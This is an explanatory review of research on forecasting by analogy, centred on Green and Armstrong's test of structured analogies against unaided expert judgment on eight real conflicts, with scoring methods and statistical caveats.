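# Forecasting by Analogy in Conflict and Technology-Diffusion Research: Measured Accuracy and Its Bearing on AI

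## What is forecasting by analogy, and how is its accuracy measured?

Forecasting by analogy means predicting how a situation will turn out from how similar situations turned out before. The situation being forecast is the target, and an analogue is a past case with a known outcome that someone judges similar to it. For example, a negotiator might expect a nurses' strike to end in a pay rise because the last two did, or a manufacturer might expect a new kind of television to sell the way colour sets did. The usual alternative is unaided judgment, where a person who knows something about the subject forecasts without any method to follow.

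One research tradition predicts decisions, such as whether a union will strike or a government will back down. One of its methods is structured analogies, in which experts list and rate similar past cases and a fixed rule turns their answers into a forecast. The other tradition predicts adoption curves, which show how many people will have bought a new product by a given year, often by putting figures from earlier products into an equation called the Bass model.

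A 1970s school textbook project produced both an unaided forecast and an analogical one for the same target. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes working with a team on a high-school course in judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the finished draft would take. These unaided guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox could think of quite a few. About 40% of them had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

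Here the textbook is the target, the other teams are the analogues, and the guesses of 18 to 30 months are unaided judgment. Fox knew about the analogues, but he didn't use them until somebody asked about them, and his own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky later named the two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view. A person taking the inside view reasons from the plan and the progress so far. *From Nobel Prize to project management* defines the outside view as one based on knowledge of actual performance in a reference class of comparable projects. Kahneman advises starting from the record of the class and then adjusting. For example, if all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York, your best guess at her height is the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school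 basketball team, you revise the guess upward. Fox's remark that the project team was a little below average was this kind of adjustment.

The story is weak evidence because it covers only one project and Fox was working from memory. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke" and says it should not count in favour of the method. Fox's figures also implied a 40% chance that the book would never be finished, which one finished book can neither confirm nor refute.

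### How informal analogies go wrong

Policymakers often use analogues, mostly without a procedure. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, the forecasting researchers who ran the first published test of structured analogies, give examples in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004). They cite Breuning's finding that a third of the testimony at a US Senate hearing on the country's first development aid program rested on analogies. They suspect that people in this position rush, and stop looking once they find one case that supports the forecast they already favour.

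Their illustration comes from Stewart and Leschine (1986), *Judgment and Analysis in Oil Spill Risk Assessment*, which compares how different assessments handled data and uncertainty. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved a new oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied only on Milford Haven, a British oil port they considered the most comparable site. Stewart and Leschine objected that the port had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In February 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

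The spill in Wales doesn't show what would have happened in Maine, and one accident isn't enough to estimate an accident rate. Stewart and Leschine's 1986 objection was sound with or without the spill. An analogue is useful only if its outcome is known, and Milford Haven's outcome wasn't yet known on the question that mattered to Eastport. Looking at a second and third port would have helped, if only by showing how much the record varied.

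Stopping early does more damage when the first case to come to mind is a poor one, and psychologists have some evidence that it often is. Gentner's (2025) encyclopedia entry, *Analogy*, distinguishes surface similarity, where the people, places and objects look alike, from relational similarity, where the same causes and constraints connect them. Relational similarity is what makes an inference from one case to another useful. In early laboratory studies, people mostly recalled cases with surface similarity and missed those with relational similarity. Critics replied that memorising stories for an experiment is nothing like ordinary reasoning, and that people produce many more analogies when they are arguing for a position.

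Trench and Minervino tried to settle this in 2015 with popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that their participants had already seen. Participants had to argue a point about a new scenario that was analogous to one in a film. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them retrieved and used it, compared with 30% when it did not. Gentner qualifies this by noting that surface and structure often go together in ordinary life, so a superficial match can still be a good one, and that people get better at retrieving purely structural matches as they gain expertise in a field. This effect of expertise is one reason for a forecaster to collect analogues from experts instead of from whoever is available.

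The best-known failures come from foreign policy. At Munich in 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain accepted Hitler's demand for part of Czechoslovakia, and a world war followed anyway. A generation of American leaders concluded that giving way to an aggressor brings a worse war later. While deciding whether to intervene massively in Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson wrote a private note that began "To give in = another Munich" (quoted in *Beware of Munich*, Khong, 2021). Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly warned that Vietnam was not another Munich, but he did not persuade Johnson.

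*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) draws on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to argue that leaders use analogies to reach their decisions, and that three analogies (Korea, Munich, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu) can account for the choices the United States made in Vietnam. Alternatively, a president might decide on war first and find the historical parallel afterwards. If that happened with Munich, the parallel was never a forecast, and its failure is not evidence against forecasting by analogy.

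Khong's later essay also points out that the lesson of Munich depends on assuming that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler and avoided the war, which nobody observed. A policymaker who infers the benefits of firmness from Munich is therefore relying on an outcome that never occurred, a worse version of the problem with Milford Haven.

Informal use also offers no way to choose between analogues that point in different directions. Khong worries that American officials will compare a crisis over Taiwan to Munich, and so overrate the case for force. Joseph Nye, in articles that Chatham House's *International relations* (2022) summarises, thinks Americans dealing with China should remember how the powers sleepwalked into the First World War. Both comparisons are about the same rivalry, so an official can find a respectable precedent for either policy.

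Richard Neustadt and Ernest May argued in *Thinking in Time* (1986) that analogies can mislead when people don't recognise and account for differences in context, according to the Wilson Center's *The Promise and Perils of Historical Analogy*. They traced a series of bad forecasts that American leaders had made about other governments to poorly chosen and poorly examined analogues, and proposed an elaborate procedure for doing better.

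All of this is good evidence that analogues can mislead, but much weaker evidence about how often they do. Writers on Vietnam start from a disaster and work back to the reasoning behind it, so they are less likely to include leaders who reasoned from a past case and got it right. Measuring how often analogues mislead requires a set of scored forecasts, including the ones that came true.

### Scoring a forecast

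In conflict research, forecasters usually choose from a list of possible outcomes. For a hostile takeover, the options might be that the bid fails, succeeds at the offer price, or succeeds at a premium. The score is the percentage of correct choices, and interpreting it requires knowing the number of options. Random guessing is right 33% of the time with three options, 25% with four and 17% with six. A score of 35% is therefore barely better than guessing with three options, but about twice as good with six.

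Someone also has to decide which option was correct, because real events don't always fit the wording of the options. Green and Armstrong asked five people who knew how the conflicts had ended to rate how well each option matched events. They treated the option with the highest median rating as the right answer.

To compare two methods, Green and Armstrong use error reduction, the share of the comparison method's wrong forecasts that the other method avoids. If A_C is the percentage correct for the comparison method and A_X the percentage correct for the method of interest, then

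error reduction = [(100 − A_C) − (100 − A_X)] / (100 − A_C) × 100

In Green and Armstrong's main comparison, the comparison method was right 32% of the time on average and the new one 46%, so their error rates were 68% and 54%. The error reduction is the difference between those rates divided by the comparison method's rate, or 14/68, which is about 21%.

Researchers can also measure error reduction against chance, which puts questions with three options and questions with six on the same scale. The reduction is negative when forecasters do worse than guessing. If all of them miss a four-option question, their error rate is 100%, compared with 75% for guessing, so the error reduction is −33%.

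The 21% error reduction here corresponds to a gain of 14 percentage points in accuracy, not 21. The same gain in points also produces a larger error reduction when the comparison method was already accurate. Going from 90% to 95% correct halves the error, while going from 32% to 37% cuts it by only 7%. It's safest to look at the raw percentages as well.

Forecasts of quantities need a different score, since a forecast of months or sales is almost never exactly right. The simplest is the percentage error, the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome. The textbook took 96 months. The middle of the team's guesses was 24 months, an error of 75%. The range that Fox's analogues implied, seven to ten years, missed by 12.5% at the low end and 25% at the high end. This measure favors low guesses, because their error can't exceed 100%, while the error of a high guess has no limit. For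 product sales, researchers can instead divide the average error by the product's mean sales, which keeps one year of very low sales from dominating the result.

These scores are worth little if the forecaster has already seen the outcomes. An out-of-sample test uses only outcomes that played no part in building the forecast. Anyone can adjust an adoption curve to match ten years of past sales closely, but a close fit is poor evidence about the eleventh year. A proper test fits the curve using only data available when the forecast was made, then scores the forecast against later outcomes.

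Researchers like to test forecasts on real conflicts that are already over, because they can score the forecasts immediately. The main risk is that an expert recognises the conflict and remembers the outcome instead of forecasting it. Green and Armstrong disguised past conflicts where they thought it necessary, asked the experts whether they recognised them, and excluded the responses in the eight cases where someone did. They also chose their main rule for turning analogues into a forecast before they tested its accuracy. If they had tried enough rules and chosen one afterwards, at least one would probably have looked accurate by luck.

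### Why a method needs a rival

A method that gets 60% of its forecasts right may be good or bad, depending on how hard the cases are to predict. Green and Armstrong's unaided experts were right 73% of the time about a nurses' pay dispute and never right about a telecommunications takeover. A new method tested on disputes like the nurses' could therefore get excellent results without being any better than unaided judgment. The only way to rule this out is to have a rival method forecast the same cases.

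Chance is the easiest baseline to compare a forecasting method against, but the least informative. People facing a strike or an invasion would otherwise ask someone knowledgeable, so the comparison that matters to them is with unaided judgment. The unaided forecasters should preferably know about as much as those using the method, because otherwise any gain in accuracy may come from the people's knowledge rather than the method.

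By this standard, there was very little evidence before 2004. Green and Armstrong searched citation databases and the web, and wrote to two mailing lists of forecasting and decision researchers with a total of more than 800 members. Philip Schrodt had already looked for studies comparing the accuracy of analogies with that of any other method in foreign policy conflicts, and had found none. In marketing, McIntyre, Achabal and Miller had tested a way of forecasting sales during promotions from similar past promotions. They compared their method with an expert buyer's forecasts for two products and found it no more accurate.

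The wider search found one relevant study, a 1994 experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross that resembles the case of Kahneman's textbook. They asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take them. Unaided, people were too optimistic. Those who first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic, especially if they described how the earlier tasks related to this one, and proportionately twice as many of them finished within their own estimate. This result favours analogues over unaided judgment, but finishing within an estimate is a test of optimism more than of accuracy, since a person who allowed far too much time would also pass.

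## Did structured analogies beat unaided experts on eight real conflicts?

Structured analogies beat unaided experts on average. Green and Armstrong asked experts to forecast the outcomes of eight real conflicts. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided forecasts. But eight conflicts is a small sample, and the two groups of experts may have differed in more than their method.

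### The procedure

Green and Armstrong knew of no research on how to structure the use of analogues, so they started with a simple five-step procedure. An administrator organises the forecast, and experts supply the knowledge.

1. The administrator writes a short but complete description of the target, after taking advice from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases. If possible, the description comes with a list of possible outcomes.
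2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations. Green and Armstrong suggest at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogues as possible, without yet considering how similar they are to the target.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences between each analogue and the target, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the target outcome closest to what happened in the analogue.
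5. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast by a rule chosen beforehand.

In the experiment, the administrator took the outcome of the analogue with the highest similarity rating. If there was a tie, they chose the outcome with the most support among all the expert's analogues.

Listing cases before judging them should make experts less likely to stop at the first one that suits them. The method uses a fixed rule because Green and Armstrong assumed that experts have useful information but do not process complex information reliably.

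### A completed questionnaire

Green and Armstrong print one completed questionnaire, about a conflict they call Telco Takeover. Localville, a telephone company based in a small American town, had offered to sell its mobile business to a larger rival, Expander. Expander refused, because its policy was to offer local calls as well as mobile service in any new territory. In August 2001 it bid for the whole company instead, at $43 a share, more than 40% above the market price. Localville's board rejected the bid. The experts had four outcomes to choose from:

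- A: the bid fails completely
- B: Expander buys only the mobile business
- C: the bid succeeds at about $43 a share
- D: the bid succeeds at a substantial premium

The expert came up with three analogues, all from personal or family experience.

| Analogue | Expert's comparison with the target | Similarity (0–10) | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank takeover | Same issue, different industry | 8 | C |
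| Merger of government agencies | Also a takeover, but ordered by the government | 4 | D |
| Merger of two facilities | Combined similar operations | 3 | B |

The bank takeover has the highest rating, so the forecast is C. The expert, who had more than 20 years' experience managing conflicts, spent an hour on the task and discussed it with two people. The expert's own forecast was also C, and the expert saw almost no chance that more time would change it.

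C was wrong. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) identifies the companies as Alltel and CenturyTel. Alltel bought CenturyTel's mobile business, which is outcome B. The only analogue with a similar outcome was the facility merger, which the expert had rated lowest. Under this rule the administrator uses only the top-rated analogue, but four rules that pooled all the analogues did worse overall.

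None of the eight unaided forecasts of this conflict was right, and only one of the 12 forecasts from structured analogies was. Forecasters may have rejected the right answer because they had read in the description that Expander had already turned down the mobile business once.

### The eight conflicts and the experts

The conflicts ranged from a dispute over one employee's salary to a possible war. Each description was at most two pages long, and most disguised the names of the people and places involved.

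| Conflict | What the experts had to forecast | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | How a government would resolve a sit-in by artists who wanted more generous support | 6 |
| Distribution Channel | Whether a supermarket chain would accept an appliance maker's new plan for selling in its stores | 3 |
| 55% Pay Plan | Whether American football players would strike for 55% of gross revenue, and for how long | 4 |
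| Nurses Dispute | Whether a pay negotiation would end on the nurses' terms, the hospital's terms or a compromise | 3 |
| Personal Grievance | What would come of mediation over an employee's salary band | 4 |
| Telco Takeover | How the standoff between the two telephone companies would end | 4 |
| Water Dispute | Whether a country would release more river water, or its downstream neighbour would bomb its dam or declare war | 3 |
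| Zenith Investment | Whether a manufacturer would order one, two or no plants using an expensive new technology | 3 |

Green and Armstrong looked for experts by emailing mailing lists for specialists in conflict management, employment relations, marketing, forecasting and international politics. They also approached a university politics department and 15 experts chosen for convenience. They sent people only the conflicts likely to be relevant to their field, and otherwise relied on recipients to judge their own expertise. Sixty-six people took part, and on the average list only about 1.3% of addresses produced a participant. Four of the 66 were graduate students standing in for their professor.

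Some experts received the structured-analogies questionnaire, while others received only the description and the list of outcomes, with no instructions on how to forecast. Green and Armstrong asked some people in each group to discuss the problem with colleagues, but this made no difference to accuracy, so they combined the solo and collaborative forecasts.

### The result

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

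| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telco Takeover | 25% | 0% (8) | 8% (12) | +8 |
| Artists Protest | 17% | 10% (20) | 27% (11) | +17 |
| 55% Pay Plan | 25% | 18% (11) | 57% (14) | +39 |
| Personal Grievance | 25% | 31% (13) | 36% (14) | +5 |
| Zenith Investment | 33% | 36% (14) | 38% (8) | +2 |
| Distribution Channel | 33% | 38% (17) | 50% (12) | +12 |
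| Water Dispute | 33% | 50% (8) | 92% (12) | +42 |
| Nurses Dispute | 33% | 73% (15) | 57% (14) | −16 |
| Average | 28% | 32% (106) | 46% (97) | +14 |

Structured analogies did better than unaided experts on seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the Nurses Dispute, where unaided experts did very well. It ended in a compromise, which is easy to guess when one side wants 7% and the other is offering 5%.

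The averages give each conflict equal weight, however many forecasts it attracted. Weighting every forecast equally gives almost the same result, about 46% against 33%. Green and Armstrong reported the same averages, 46% and 32%, when they published the study in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2007.

Green's (2003) doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports an earlier count from the same research, in which structured analogies were right 45% of the time and experts without a formal method a third of the time. Green and Armstrong then recruited more people and the figures hardly changed, which weakens any suspicion that they kept recruiting until the results looked good.

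Structured analogies reduced error by 21% relative to unaided experts, as worked out earlier (20% from the unrounded percentages). Guessing is wrong 72% of the time. Structured analogies reduced that error by 25% and unaided experts by only about 6%, so the usual practice of asking an expert was hardly better than guessing on these conflicts.

These figures are for forecasts from single questionnaires, but the procedure requires at least five experts. A panel could do better by taking the most common answer. More than half of the structured-analogies forecasts were right on three conflicts (the 55% Pay Plan, the Water Dispute and the Nurses Dispute), so the most common answer would have been right on at least those three. More than half of the unaided forecasts were right only on the Nurses Dispute.

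### Could the gain be luck?

Green and Armstrong report a one-tailed P value of 0.04 from a permutation test, meaning that if the method made no difference, an average gain at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time. In that case, each conflict's gain could just as easily have been a loss of the same size, so the eight conflicts have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations of gains and losses. The actual losses add up to 16 points, all from the Nurses Dispute. A combination produces an average gain at least as large as the actual one only if its losses add up to 16 points or less. Of the 256 combinations, 11 meet this condition, which is 4.3%.

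The test is one-tailed, meaning it counts only combinations that favour structured analogies. Including equally extreme results in the other direction doubles the figure to 8.6%, above the usual 5% threshold. Green and Armstrong justify the one-tailed test by their hypothesis that structured analogies would be more accurate, which is a normal defence. But a reader who thought beforehand that the procedure might make forecasts less accurate, for example by fixing experts' attention on a misleading case, should prefer the 8.6%.

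Most of the gain comes from two conflicts, the Water Dispute and the 55% Pay Plan, which together contribute 81 points, while the other six contribute a net 28. Without those two, the average gain falls from about 14 points to about 5, and the same test gives a P value of 0.17. But removing only the two best results makes almost any finding look worse. The median gain of 10 points, which the extremes don't affect, is probably a fairer guess at the gain in a typical conflict in this set.

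Winning seven conflicts out of eight is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of those wins each depended on a single forecast. On Zenith Investment, three of eight structured-analogies forecasts were right, compared with five of 14 unaided ones. If one of those three had been wrong, unaided judgment would have been more accurate. One more wrong structured-analogies forecast would also have put unaided judgment ahead on Personal Grievance, and would have left the two methods tied at zero on Telco Takeover.

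### Were the two groups of experts alike?

Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. In their first mailing, to members of a conflict management association, they sent equal numbers of the structured-analogies and unaided-judgment versions. The structured-analogies version took more effort, and fewer people returned it. Most later mailings therefore asked for structured analogies, and the last ones went out to fill gaps for particular conflicts.

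They argue that random assignment was unnecessary because they wanted people for their expertise, not as a representative sample of a larger group. But the purpose of random assignment is to make the two groups alike, so that any difference in accuracy must come from the method or from luck. People willing to complete the longer questionnaire may have been keener or better informed, and the later mailings went to different lists. However, experts with more years in conflict management were no more accurate in this study, so a difference in experience is unlikely to explain the gain.

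The experts who couldn't think of an analogue are a bigger problem. They had received the structured-analogies questionnaire, but Green and Armstrong counted their 44 forecasts as unaided, along with 62 from experts who had received no instructions on how to forecast. The 44 are nearly a third of all forecasts from people asked to use structured analogies, so experts using the method often had no analogy to forecast from. Green and Armstrong acknowledge that the method is useful only when experts can think of analogues.

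They give two reasons for counting these forecasts as unaided. Neither set of experts had analysed any analogues, and the 44 forecasts were slightly more accurate than the 62, so including them raised the average accuracy of unaided judgment. On the six conflicts with forecasts of both kinds, the extra forecasts do raise that average, from 32% to 34%.

But moving these experts also changes who is left in the structured-analogies group. Someone who can recall a similar takeover probably knows more about takeovers than someone who can't, so the experts who remain may be more accurate whatever method they use.

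The Water Dispute has the largest gain in the study, but all eight of its "unaided" forecasts came from experts who had tried to think of an analogue and failed. All 20 experts on that conflict therefore received the same questionnaire. Of the 12 who recalled an analogue, 11 correctly forecast that the water would flow, compared with four of the eight who recalled none. The analogues may have helped, or people who know about past quarrels over rivers may be better at forecasting a new one. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Telco Takeover has the same defect, though it matters little there.

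A fairer comparison groups experts by the questionnaire they received, whether or not they thought of an analogue. Medical researchers similarly keep patients who stop taking a drug in the drug group. Green and Armstrong report their results by number of analogues recalled, in enough detail to calculate this comparison for the six conflicts that had a real unaided group.

| Conflict | Correct, no method given | Correct, asked for structured analogies |
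|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | 1 of 13 (8%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| 55% Pay Plan | 2 of 9 (22%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Personal Grievance | 2 of 8 (25%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Zenith Investment | 2 of 8 (25%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Distribution Channel | 5.5 of 12 (46%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Nurses Dispute | 8 of 12 (67%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Average | 32% | 43% |

(The half point comes from an answer on Distribution Channel that covered two outcomes at once, which earned half credit.)

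The gain is still 11 points, compared with the original 14, even with the Water Dispute excluded and the experts who recalled no analogies counted against the method. Structured analogies are more accurate in four of six conflicts, and the permutation test gives a one-tailed P value of 0.06. This is the best evidence in the study that the method helped, but the comparison is not randomised and some of the groups are as small as eight.

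### Were the conflicts a good test?

Adding more experts would not have made up for the small number of conflicts, because each conflict has only one outcome. Suppose thinking about analogues simply makes people expect moderate outcomes. They would do well on the Water Dispute, a 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria that ended with Syria releasing water, but they would have done badly if Iraq had bombed the dam, however many people made forecasts.

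Green and Armstrong cite the sample of eight conflicts as one reason for further research. Green says the conflicts are at least varied, with three employment disputes, three commercial conflicts, one civil protest and one confrontation between governments. He accepts that nobody can show they are representative, and suggests that choosing conflicts with readily available information may have skewed the selection.

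The scoring was also rough. The five people who rated how well each option matched events agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.249 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). For three of the conflicts (Personal Grievance, Nurses Dispute and Water Dispute), most raters thought no option fully matched what had happened. In Personal Grievance, two or perhaps three of the four options could count as partly right. This adds noise to all the percentages, but the same answer key applied to both methods, so there is no obvious reason for it to favour either one.

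The lists of options probably made forecasting easier than it would be in a real dispute. According to Green, the researchers wrote the lists for six of the eight conflicts after those conflicts were over, when they could make sure to include something close to the real outcome. A government or company in the middle of a dispute can't be sure that its list includes the eventual outcome. Both the 32% and the 46% may therefore be higher than the same experts would achieve in practice, but it's unclear whether the lists widened or narrowed the gap between them.

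Hindsight could have helped structured analogies in particular. The emailed instructions did not require analogues to predate the conflict, and several of the conflicts were decades old. An expert forecasting a 1982 football strike could have used the 1994 baseball strike as an analogue.

That football conflict, the 55% Pay Plan, is also the only case whose description was not disguised. It names the National Football League, the union, the chief negotiators and the date the contract expired. The players did strike, for much of the season, and an expert searching for similar disputes might have partly remembered the strike. Green and Armstrong excluded anyone who correctly identified a conflict, and the unaided experts scored only 18% on this one, below chance, so probably few people remembered the outcome. But this conflict has the largest gain left once the Water Dispute is set aside. Without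 it, the comparison by questionnaire received covers five conflicts, with an average gain of seven or eight points and a one-tailed P value of about 0.13.

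## Which experts and procedures produced the better conflict forecasts?

Most of the gain from structured analogies came from experts who could recall at least two analogues. Their forecasts were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for experts who recalled one and 34% for experts who received the same questionnaire but could recall none.

Green and Armstrong also compared experts by how they knew about their analogues, how experienced they were and whether they had talked to colleagues. They compared their fixed rule with the experts' own forecasts as well. The table gives the average percentage correct across the eight conflicts, with the number of forecasts in brackets. The figures in the two rows marked "about" were converted from error reductions.

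| Comparison | First group | Second group | One-tailed P | How the groups arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more analogues, or only one | 56% (44) | 38% (53) | 0.02 | Observed |
| Direct or second-hand knowledge of the analogue | 49% (50) | 37% (45) | 0.07 | Observed |
| Two or more analogues and direct knowledge of the closest, or any other case | 60% (23) | 39% (72) | 0.04 | Observed |
| Five or more years as a conflict specialist, or fewer | about 43% | about 47% | – | Observed |
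| High or low self-rated experience of similar conflicts | about 40% | about 50% | – | Observed |
| Discussed the problem with others, or worked alone | 42% (22) | 44% (75) | – | Researchers asked some experts to do it, but experts chose whether to |
| Fixed rule, or the expert's own final forecast | 46% (97) | 42% (94) | – | Researchers applied both to the same experts |

"Observed" means that Green and Armstrong grouped the experts afterwards by something they could not assign, such as whether an expert remembered two takeovers. They fully controlled only the last comparison.

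### Experts with several analogues

Green and Armstrong report error reductions for each conflict, from which it is possible to work out the number of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | No analogue | One analogue | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telco Takeover | 0 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 7 |
| Artists Protest | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 4 |
| 55% Pay Plan | 0 of 2 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Personal Grievance | 2 of 5 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
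| Zenith Investment | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Distribution Channel | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Water Dispute | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Nurses Dispute | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 4 |

Experts with two or more analogues forecast more accurately than experts with one on six of the eight conflicts. This gain doesn't depend on the Water Dispute, which contributed so much to the main result, because that conflict is one of the two exceptions. Green and Armstrong gained little by accepting forecasts only from experts with three or more analogues. The error reduction against chance rose from 39% to 42%, or about two percentage points of accuracy.

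A second analogue helps, which is odd because the fixed rule uses lower-rated analogues only to break ties. Most likely, an expert with several analogues can give the superficial ones a low rating, while an expert with only one has to use it even if the resemblance is superficial.

A rough calculation, which ignores differences between conflicts, suggests that choosing among analogues mattered more than having better ones to begin with. One of Green and Armstrong's rules pooled all 210 analogues, dividing each expert's among the possible outcomes in proportion to their similarity ratings. The right outcomes received a 40% share. The 53 analogues from experts with only one pointed to the right outcome 38% of the time, so the other 157, from experts with several, must have been right only about 41% of the time. The top-rated analogues from experts with several were right 56% of the time.

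### Direct experience of the analogue

The questionnaire asked experts how they knew about each analogue. Green and Armstrong expected experts who had been closer to the events to forecast better because they would know more about them. Green and Armstrong counted 45 forecasts as based on the expert's own experience, and added five based on the experience of someone close, such as a wife or brother-in-law. These 50 forecasts were right 49% of the time, compared with 37% for forecasts based on second-hand accounts.

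Experts who both recalled at least two analogues and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, the best figure in the study. Green and Armstrong report this figure in the abstract of the published paper, next to the 46% for the method as a whole.

But direct experience seems to have added little for experts who already had several analogues. These experts made 44 forecasts, with an average accuracy of 56%. If the 23 forecasts from experts with direct experience were right 60% of the time, the other 21 were right roughly half the time. Much of that gap of eight or nine points could be luck, because both groups are small. The 23 forecasts were spread over eight conflicts, or about three for each, so changing one from right to wrong would lower that conflict's score by about 33 points and the overall average by about four.

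Meeting both conditions is also no guarantee. The expert in the Telco Takeover example met them and was still wrong.

### Years of experience and discussion with colleagues

Using structured analogies, experts with at least five years as conflict management specialists reduced error by 21% relative to chance, slightly less than the 26% reduction by those with fewer years. Experts who rated their experience with similar conflicts highly reduced error by 16%, compared with 31% for those who rated it low.

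The second gap is equivalent to about 11 percentage points of accuracy, almost as large as the 12-point gain from direct experience but in the opposite direction. Yet the two measures are close in meaning, since someone who has lived through a similar conflict should also report having experience with similar conflicts. One is unlikely to make forecasts much better while the other makes them much worse. More likely, differences of this size arise by chance in groups this small, which is a reason to doubt the gain from direct experience too.

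Green also concluded in the earlier thesis that expertise did not appear to affect accuracy. This surprised the experts Green consulted, who had expected experts to forecast better than students whatever method they used.

Discussion with colleagues didn't improve accuracy either. Experts who discussed the conflict were right 42% of the time, compared with 44% for those who worked alone. They were less accurate even though they reported more experience in conflict management, a median of 14 years compared with five. They also took longer, a median of 45 minutes compared with 30, not counting their colleagues' time. Green and Armstrong therefore recommend that experts work alone, which saves time.

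This is a weak test of discussion. Most of the later mailings asked for collaboration, but only 22 of the 97 forecasts came from people who collaborated, and they chose how to do it, so even a brief chat would have counted. Later researchers tested organised group meetings, which are a different procedure.

### Why the fixed rule beat the experts

After listing and rating their analogues, most experts also made a forecast of their own. Later researchers call this version semi-structured analogies, because the expert makes the final forecast instead of a rule. These forecasts were right 42% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided judgment (one-tailed P = 0.06). About ten points of the method's 14-point gain over unaided judgment were therefore present without the fixed rule, which added the other four.

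The four-point gap between 42% and 46% comes from experts whose forecasts were inconsistent with their own analogues. This happened in 22 cases, and those forecasts were right 25% of the time, slightly below chance. Applying the rule to the same analogues would have given the right answer 45% of the time. That is a difference of four or five forecasts, enough to account for the whole gap. Green and Armstrong explain that analogies are useful only if people use them.

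This comparison avoids the main weakness of the others. The same people, using the same analogues, supplied both sets of forecasts, so differences in knowledge or effort can't explain the result. The rule probably helps, but the evidence is weak because there are so few cases. The rule and the expert disagreed in 22 cases. The rule was right in about ten of them, the expert in five or six, and neither in the rest. If neither were better, a split of at least ten to five in the rule's favour would occur about 15% of the time.

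### Imagining 100 similar situations

In a separate test with students, reported in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2007), Green and Armstrong found that forecasts based on frequencies were no more accurate than others. They asked some students to assume that there were 100 similar situations and to say how many would end in each of the possible ways. Other students picked the most likely outcome. The result matters because listing analogues might help experts only by making them think of the target as one of many similar situations. If so, telling people to think in frequencies should work as well with less effort, since they wouldn't need to recall real cases.

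Griffin and Buehler (1999), in *Frequency, probability, and prediction*, found much the same with personal projects. They compared students' forecasts for individual real-life projects with their forecasts of how often a set of projects would turn out a certain way. When different students made the two kinds of forecast, both kinds were similarly overoptimistic. When the same students made both, they were more cautious about the set, though still too optimistic.

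A third, similar result is weaker evidence. Green (2008), in *Assessing probabilistic forecasts about particular situations*, reused the conflict data and converted percentages, frequencies and experts' analogues into probabilities for each outcome. These forecasts were no more skilful than forecasts that named one outcome. But Green scored them by absolute error, which favours exaggerated probabilities. Suppose a strike has a 60% chance. A forecaster who says 60% assigns an average of 52% to the actual outcome (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one who claims to be certain of a strike averages 60% and so scores better. Probabilities could therefore contain useful information and still show no advantage under this score.

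A lack of information would explain the result of the student experiment. A student who knows of no similar disputes has nothing to count, so giving numbers out of 100 only restates a guess, whereas an expert who remembers three strikes has three outcomes to work from. The results don't establish that real cases help and imagined ones don't, because the students and experts took part in separate tests and nobody gave both tasks to comparable people. Experts with only one real case also did little better than experts with none, so recalling a case is not enough by itself.

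### Does recalling cases cause better forecasts?

The best way to find out is to randomly assign some forecasters to recall past cases. Researchers have done this with people forecasting their own projects. In the computer-assignment experiment described earlier, Buehler and colleagues (1994) randomly divided students into three groups. The first group forecast without recalling anything beforehand. The second first described when they had finished similar assignments. The third did the same, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

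| Group | Average forecast (days) | Average actual time (days) | Average size of error (days) | Finished by the forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall before forecasting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recall alone made no significant difference, even though these students had just written that they usually finished about a day before the deadline. Linking the past to the present removed the optimism, so that students overestimated about as often as they underestimated, but the average error stayed the same size. These students also don't seem to have based their forecasts on the times they recalled, because the two weren't significantly correlated.

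The students had deadlines of one or two weeks and remembered usually finishing 1.3 days early. Applying that margin to the new assignment as a fixed rule would have given predicted finishing dates about two and a half days too late on average, a larger bias than the first group's 1.3 days of optimism. So the advantage of a rule over judgment in the eight conflicts may not carry over to other kinds of forecast.

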